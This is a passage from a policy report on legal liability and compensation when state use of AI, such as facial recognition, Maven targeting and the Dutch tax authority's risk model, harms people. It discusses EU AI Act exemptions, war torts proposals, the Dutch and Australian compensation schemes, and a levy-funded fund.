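| Product claim for injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little evidence | In theory |
| Human rights claim against the state | Yes | Yes | Yes, though evidence may be secret | Usually not for the strike itself |

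**A police database.** Suppose police find Tariq's face by running an image from a security camera through their own database. He still has the complaint and the logs, but his right to an explanation becomes uncertain because Article 86 allows other laws to restrict it, and EU rules on police data let countries withhold information that could obstruct an investigation. He also gains a protection similar to Detroit's, because police who search recorded images for a face may not base a decision with harmful legal effects solely on the result.

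The AI Act does not apply if an intelligence agency uses the software only for national security. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them, so a private contractor working for the agency is exempt too. Tariq therefore loses the Act's rights to complain and to get an explanation, as well as its logging requirement. The Council of Europe treaty does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with human rights law.

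A hand-over between agencies can cause the same loss. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", meaning the body that uses the system. If the intelligence agency runs the match and gives the border guards only a name, the agency uses the system but the guards take the decision, so each could tell Tariq to ask the other.

The claimant could still bring a product liability claim, because the directive has no security exemption. Its disclosure rule would help much less, since the court has to weigh the protection of confidential information and the EU treaties let governments withhold information they consider essential to their security. Against the state, the claimant would depend on the procedures for reviewing secret files.

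**An airstrike abroad.** Suppose the software matches Tariq with a militia commander while he is visiting Iraq, and a European air force kills him. The AI Act's exclusion still applies, and the Council of Europe treaty does not cover national defence. The European Convention on Human Rights may not apply either. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 2025 it accepted jurisdiction over Russian attacks on Ukraine, but those were part of a planned campaign to take control of territory.

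In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the strike killed many civilians. Germany's highest civil court rejected relatives' claims for compensation in 2016, holding that German state liability law does not cover the army's operations abroad. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately.

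The product claim might be possible even here. Under EU rules on which country's law applies, a product claim can fall under the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product if nobody sold it where the victim lived or was injured. A Dutch court could perhaps apply Dutch product law if a company had sold faulty targeting software to the Dutch air force. No court seems to have decided such a case. Tariq's family would have to learn what software the air force used and show that the software was at fault, rather than the intelligence or the commander's judgement. The al-Rawi and Minab families could not use this route, because it depends on a sale in the EU and the American military was the customer.

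### Why governments insisted on the exemptions

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state alone, so on this view the EU had no power to write rules for its members' intelligence agencies, however sensible the rules. *Recital 24* of the preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also argues that the law of war and other international law are a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. An agency that had to explain each match could reveal whom it was watching, and a regulator's inspection could expose that information to more people.

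Critics dispute the argument about powers. A legal scholar's Verfassungsblog article, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Privacy International* (2020), for instance, the court considered a British power to make telephone companies hand over customer data to intelligence agencies. It held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. But it accepted that EU privacy rules do not apply when a state collects data itself without imposing duties on companies. The critics' case is therefore strongest for private contractors, which Article 2(3) exempts along with the agencies they work for.

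The Verfassungsblog article also questions whether anyone can reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. A terrorism suspect at an airport could fall under either, and the agency that labels the operation has an interest in which label applies. The word "exclusively" in the exemption limits this problem somewhat. According to the preamble, the Act covers systems sold for both military and police use and military systems that police later adopt, but it does not cover an intelligence agency's use of the same product for national security.

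In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi said that checking a military system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Another person in the article replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Such standards can make equipment more reliable, but the army enforces them as the buyer, and a family whose house the army bombs has no right to invoke them.

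*Cop out*, a study of the Act's security exemptions by the campaign group Statewatch, covers police and border agencies as well as intelligence agencies. It lists uses of AI proposed in studies for EU institutions, such as detecting "irregular travelling patterns" and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. When it wrote the study, Statewatch did not know of any agency using AI for these purposes.

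The governments' secrecy argument is a good reason to exempt security agencies from explaining their decisions, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from keeping logs. An intelligence agency could keep a complete record of each match, show it only to a judge with a security clearance and reveal nothing to the person concerned. Even if EU lawmakers could not require this, national parliaments can, and the AI Act does not stop them from applying its logging rules to their own armies and intelligence agencies.

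## Paying without proof of fault: proposed funds and the Dutch compensation scheme

Most of the claims described so far fail because the claimant cannot prove that the state broke the law, that it used an AI system, or that the system changed the outcome. A payment that depended only on the harm would avoid those questions. The al-Rawi family could have proved harm, because the United States admitted killing Abdul-Rahman, but no rule obliged anyone to pay them. Two American proposals would create such a rule. The Netherlands has already tried a flat payment for tens of thousands of families whom its tax authority had treated as cheats.

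### War torts

A tort is a wrong that entitles the injured person to compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has argued since 2016 that war needs an equivalent. She began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. *War Torts* (2016) describes a gap in criminal law. A war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, and there is neither if a weapon picks the wrong target even though its makers and users took care.

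The rule that makes commanders answer for their subordinates does not fill the gap, because it applies only when a commander fails to prevent or punish someone else's crime, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Some writers would therefore make it a crime to use such weapons carelessly. Crootof thinks this would go too far. Fatal accidents are common in war, so every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons.

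She would make the state pay instead, because it buys the weapons, decides how to use them and has the money. Its liability would be strict, meaning it would pay even if everyone had taken care. Courts already apply strict liability to activities such as keeping dangerous animals. If victims had to prove fault, they could rarely trace an unpredictable machine's mistake to one careless person, and a careful army could use the machine as often as it liked without compensating the people it harmed. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk, which would be hard to prove about a student who stepped outside because he heard a noise.

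The 2016 proposal covered only serious violations of the law of war. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article that reuses the title, extended the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians. This makes it useful for decision-support systems like Maven, where a person approves the strike and a mistake may break no law. A victim's family would no longer have to show how the military chose its target to receive compensation.

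Abraham (2023) points out in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the 2022 article does not settle whether states should pay for all harm or only for careless harm, what evidence claimants would need, or what remedies they could get. The article also leaves open whether the injured person or their government would bring the claim. If the right belonged to governments, the al-Rawis would need Iraq to press a claim against an important ally. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) compares the bodies that might hear claims, including a tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund and domestic courts. In Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts*, she argues for a permanent institution that would cover every war.

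Somebody would also have to set the amounts, which can go badly. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during its occupation and military campaign there. The judges awarded lump sums for whole categories of damage without explaining how they had calculated them, and one judge wrote that the sums seemed "snatched from thin air". A war torts body could avoid this criticism by publishing a scale of payments before it heard any claims.

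### Extending the contractors' insurance to civilians

Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, start from a scheme that the United States has run since the Second World War for civilians who work for its military contractors. A state would pay any civilian whom its military operations harmed, lawfully or not. The contractor scheme works like this:

1. Under the Defense Base Act of 1941, a contractor must insure its employees overseas. The government usually reimburses the premiums.
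2. If an employee is hurt or killed, the insurer pays for medical care and replaces part of the lost wages, no matter who was at fault.
3. If a war-risk hazard caused the injury, the government takes over the cost under the War Hazards Compensation Act of 1942.

The act, whose text the Department of Labor publishes, defines these hazards broadly. They include the use of weapons against "an attack or an imagined attack", so the scheme can cover a cook whom nervous soldiers shoot by mistake. Insurers and the Labor Department handle the claims, not the unit that fired. This may be the feature most worth copying, because the commander doesn't get to decide whether a payment would serve the mission.

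The scheme can also handle a large caseload. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Base Act (DBA)*, it had dealt with 49,472 cases since September 2001, including 1,584 deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, and paid nearly $200 million in 2008. The 2008 payments were more than 60 times the $3 million a year that Congress later allowed for condolence payments to foreign civilians.

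The scheme's method of setting amounts would transfer less well. Benefits depend on wages, and a surviving spouse normally receives half of what the dead employee earned. An Iraqi labourer on $400 a month would leave a widow $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The Department of Labor's *Federal (WHCA) Procedure Manual* explains that the minimum benefits in the underlying law do not apply, so very low payments are not raised. A foreign worker's parents qualify only if the worker had been supporting them and left no spouse or child.

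The contractors' formula would have given Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family little beyond funeral costs unless he had been supporting his parents while he studied. It would have given no more for a child killed at the Minab school. Any version for civilians would need a fixed minimum payment for each death, which would also spare officials from investigating the earnings of people in a war zone.

The contractor scheme pays for an employee's detention by a hostile force, a harm that most war compensation ignores. Some countries also pay for mistaken detention at home without asking who was to blame. In 2020 Germany set a rate of €75 a day, on top of proven financial losses, for people whom its criminal courts had held and later cleared. At that rate Nadia would receive €675 for her nine days, plus her lost wages. The German law covers criminal proceedings, though, so it would probably not apply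 to a border detention like hers.

### Whether payment makes killing easier

Requiring states to pay for civilian deaths could lead them to treat those deaths as a running cost, but it is hard to see how it would encourage more deaths in lawful attacks, for which states now owe nothing. Crootof's 2016 article takes up a related distinction by the legal scholar John Coffee between tort law, which prices conduct, and criminal law, which prohibits it. She would keep both, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians would still face prosecution.

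Paying without proof of fault might not make states much more careful. Abraham notes that Crootof doubts a war torts system would directly do so, and his own research on liability in combat supports her doubt. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* (2010), an economic analysis, also suggests that compensation would have little effect on the level of risk. If so, the best argument for paying is that families need the money.

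Payment could also make armies less honest. Today the Pentagon only has to send a letter when it admits harming civilians. If each admission took $100,000 from their command's budget, the officers who assess civilian harm would have a reason to find less of it. The money should therefore come from a separate fund, and someone outside the command should be able to overturn a refusal.

Abraham objects on principle. Crootof had argued that private law often makes people pay for harm from permitted activities, such as owning a dog. Abraham replies that the owner pays for the bite, which nobody had a right to cause, whereas the law of war permits some civilian deaths. He argues that a court would contradict itself if it called such a death both lawful and a wrong that requires reparation. He would limit compensation to breaches of the law of war and give the right to claim to states, so the al-Rawis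 would be no better off. His criticism is strong against a court that assigns blame, but much weaker against an office that pays for losses without calling them wrongs. Crootof suggested having both, and Abraham accepts that this could work.

### Fraud, cost and the missing apology

Payments that are easy to claim attract false claims, a problem the United Nations faced after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Its compensation commission received about 2.7 million claims and paid fixed amounts for the most common losses so that staff did not have to value each one. The basic payment for a serious injury or a death in the family was $2,500 a person. Staff checked claims against border records showing who had been in the country. The commission finished paying in 2022, after distributing $52.4 billion from a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

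An airstrike leaves evidence that can serve the same purpose. A claims office could compare the date and place in a claim with the military's strike log, and the victim's name with death certificates, hospital records and neighbours' accounts. Fixed payments also remove the incentive to exaggerate a loss, but they do not settle who was a civilian. One local source listed al-Rawi as a member of a militia. The standard the Pentagon already uses, "more likely than not", seems reasonable, because an office that required certainty about civilian status would reject many honest families.

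The cost of paying is large but not absurd. Donilon and colleagues put the number of civilians who died as a direct result of the wars after the September 2001 attacks at more than 400,000. At an illustrative $100,000 each:

400,000 × $100,000 = $40 billion

Researchers at Brown University have estimated that those wars cost the United States about $8 trillion, so the payments would have added half of one per cent. The United States would owe less than this because other forces killed many of these people, but compensation for injuries and destroyed homes would add to the bill. Donilon and colleagues see the bill as an advantage because taxpayers would see a cost of war that is now largely hidden.

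Compensation cannot easily provide an admission of wrongdoing. When American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon offered $6,000 for each death and said that the attack was not a war crime. President Barack Obama apologised, but *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* describes direct presidential apologies as reserved for truly exceptional cases.

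Crootof thinks states resist accepting blame more than paying. The United States offered money soon after it shot down Iran Air flight 655, but never accepted fault. She compares this with the Treaty of Versailles, where Germans hated the article accepting responsibility for the losses of the First World War because they read it as a confession of guilt. A separate legal category for harm without guilt might make states more willing to accept responsibility. But Anmar al-Rawi wanted recognition and an apology as well as money, and a payment made without any inquiry would come with even less explanation than the general's two-line letter.

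### €30,000 for each Dutch family

The compensation scheme for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best large test of paying people a flat sum after an automated system has marked them as suspect. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

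Most of the harm came from the repayment demands that followed the check. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of the family's own contribution, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

A few weeks earlier the government had promised at least €30,000, free of tax, to every parent the authority had wronged. A quick first check established only whether someone was probably a victim. Parents did not have to prove their losses, and they did not have to show that the model had selected them, which almost nobody could have done. The government also cancelled debts that families owed to public bodies and took over many of their private ones.

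By the deadline at the end of 2023, nearly 70,000 people had applied, far more than the roughly 26,000 victims in early estimates. By 2025 the agency had recognised more than 40,000. At the flat rate alone, that comes to:

40,000 × €30,000 = €1.2 billion

The Dutch government set aside about €500 million in early 2020, but by 2024 it expected the whole operation to cost more than €7 billion. Some later estimates were well above €10 billion. Most of the money went on debts, payments to children, fuller compensation and the staff needed to handle all of this.

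A parent who thought €30,000 was too little could ask for a full assessment. The agency added up the benefit it had wrongly reclaimed, a quarter of that sum again for financial harm, and €500 for every half-year of distress, along with interest and legal costs. Leaving out interest and legal costs, a family that had lost €20,000 and waited four years would be due:

€20,000 + €5,000 + 8 × €500 = €29,000

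That is less than the flat payment, so the family would wait for an assessment and receive nothing more. Most assessments ended this way. They were worthwhile for the families the scandal had hurt most, who could then use a separate procedure to claim for a lost house, career or marriage. Those claims required someone to reconstruct years of a family's life. The law gave the agency at most a year for a full assessment, but the agency regularly missed the deadline. Courts ordered it to decide and imposed penalties when it did not. In 2025, five years after the promise, ministers were moving towards standard amounts for each kind of harm and hoped to finish by the end of 2027.

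The quick payment was also late for many parents. The government had promised it by 1 May to those who applied by mid-February 2021. Even so, roughly checking claims and paying a fixed sum got money to tens of thousands of people years before individual assessment could have.

The flat payment came with no explanation of why the tax authority had suspected a particular family. Parents who wanted to know had to request their files, and some waited years for pages that officials had partly blacked out. On the same terms, the al-Rawis would have received about $31,000 soon after the American admission of December 2024, but they would still not know whether software had picked the target.

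### Robodebt and the price of settling early

Australia refunded the money it had taken but at first paid far less for the harm. From 2015 a program called Robodebt compared people's welfare records with their annual tax returns. It assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The program used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and produced false debts for more than 400,000 people.

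In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It later refunded more than A$700 million and dropped the remaining debts. A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 a person on average, and the government admitted no liability.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, then found out how officials had kept the program going despite legal warnings. The victims' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen their claim. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement, subject to the court's approval. As at Porgera, the amount rose when the claimants were in a stronger position, in this case because of the records. A fund that pays quickly should therefore not require people to give up later claims, especially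 when the payer still holds the evidence.

### Records that outlast the inquiry

Paying people is easier than finding out which company's product harmed them. Human Rights Watch points out that military AI is opaque partly for technical reasons, because users cannot see how a system reached its output. Much of the remaining opacity comes from secrecy rules, trade secrets and missing documents, which governments can address without technical advances.

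The starting point is a traceable record of each decision, kept long enough to be useful. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by the British organisation Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to make AI-based targeting traceable and to disclose which functions they use and what harm results. They also want states to stop basing target recommendations on such systems until international rules exist.

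The amount of data should not be an obstacle. Just Security cites a figure of more than 2,000 munitions used against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. One record per target would mean 2,000 files, which is tiny compared with the imagery the military already stores.

How long armies keep the files matters more. The six-month retention period in the EU's AI Act would not have helped at al-Qaim, where the coalition took almost 11 months to admit any civilian deaths and reporters asked about AI two years after the strike. A better rule would require armies to keep every record for several years, and bar them from deleting or changing it once anyone reported civilian harm. To give armies a reason to comply, the claims office could presume that software had contributed to the error whenever a record was missing, so that "no way of knowing" would count against the military instead of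 the family.

### Naming suppliers and making them answer

An army that had a record could tell a family which companies' products had contributed to the harm. A full public list might help an enemy work out how a system operates, and could expose a company's staff to reprisals. The state could instead give the family the names privately once it had admitted the harm. This would often reveal little, since the Pentagon announces large contracts and companies advertise them. A company's name would not show that its product had failed, but the family could take it to a National Contact Point or a lawyer.

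The supplier also needs to be obliged to help, which is easiest to arrange before the sale. American procurement rules already require contractors to keep many of their financial records for three years after the final payment. A similar clause could oblige a supplier to preserve the version of the software that was running on the day of a strike, answer an investigator's questions and rerun the case on the stored data. Each supplier would have to put the same clause in its subcontracts, because the company that sells the finished system may not control the model inside it. Such terms can also bind the customer, as in NSO's contracts, which require customers to hand over logs.

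Suppliers would object that helping an inquiry exposes them to lawsuits. In the US, aircraft makers take part in National Transportation Safety Board investigations, and federal law reduces this risk by keeping the board's report out of lawsuits for damages. Claimants can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI targeting would encourage suppliers to be frank about faults, but would also make it harder to sue them.

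### An investigator with a clearance

Somebody outside the chain of command would have to read the records, and would need a security clearance, the power to demand files from both the military and its suppliers, and the right to publish an unclassified summary. The UN Ombudsperson can't demand files and has to work with whatever governments send. Even the Pentagon's inspector general, who has a clearance, did not get everything the evaluators asked to see.

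An investigator may also need information that an ally keeps secret. After the Hawija explosion of 2015, the Dutch government set up an independent committee under a former justice minister, Winnie Sorgdrager. The committee took about four years and reported in January 2025 that the Dutch military had relied heavily on American information when it chose to attack. Coalition members that share targets should agree in advance to share the records too, because otherwise each could refer a victim's family to another member.

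### A levy on AI contracts

If a harmed person cannot tell which supplier was at fault, all the suppliers could pay into one compensation fund. The United States already does this for vaccines. Since 1988 manufacturers have paid a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease it protects against. The fund pays $250,000 for a death without proof of fault. A published table lists injuries and time limits. If a listed injury follows a vaccination within the set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. A fund for military AI could similarly presume that a strike caused any death within a set distance and time of it.

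The contract for Maven gives an idea of the money involved. In May 2024 the Pentagon agreed to pay Palantir up to $480 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the limit by $795 million, to $1.275 billion. The levy and the payment below are illustrations, not anyone's proposal:

$1.275 billion × 1% = $12.75 million

$12.75 million ÷ $100,000 a death = 127 deaths

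Spread over five years, this is $2.55 million a year, nearly as much as the annual limit on American condolence payments. But the five-year total would not cover the 156 deaths in the school strike at Minab, which would cost $15.6 million at the same rate. A levy of 2% would cover them and leave almost $10 million for everybody else, including the injured. If the fund paid $250,000 a death, as the vaccine programme does, a 1% levy would cover only 51 deaths. The contract's limit is the most the Pentagon may spend, so a levy on actual payments could raise less.

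Suppliers would probably add the levy to their prices, as contractors do with insurance premiums, so taxpayers would pay most of it. But the money would exist before anyone was hurt and would not depend on a commander's wishes. To make suppliers bear some of the cost, the fund could charge them more for products that investigators had found at fault. That would reward safer software only if the records showed which product had failed.

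For the al-Rawi family, most of these designs would have produced information, and only the fund would have paid:

| Design | What the family would have learned | What they would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the decision | Whether software proposed the target and what the reviewers saw | No money, but evidence for a claim |
| Disclosure of suppliers | Which companies' products the military had used | No money, but someone to complain about |
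| Duty of suppliers to cooperate | Whether the software made a mistake and would repeat it | Possibly a repair to the product |
| Cleared investigator | A summary of what went wrong, without the secret details | A public finding, and perhaps an apology that accepts the facts |
| Fund from a levy | Nothing about the cause | $100,000 in the illustration |

The answers might have disappointed the family. If Maven had correctly found a militia's weapons and an analyst had then missed the people nearby, no supplier would have been at fault. The fund would owe the family the same amount whether or not a supplier was at fault.

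If Palantir's first $480 million contract had carried a 1% levy, paid in evenly from May 2024, the fund would have held about $560,000 when the coalition admitted the deaths that December, enough to pay five families. The al-Rawis could have received their money within weeks, without signing away any rights, while an investigator spent the next year finding out how the missile came to hit a car outside their house.
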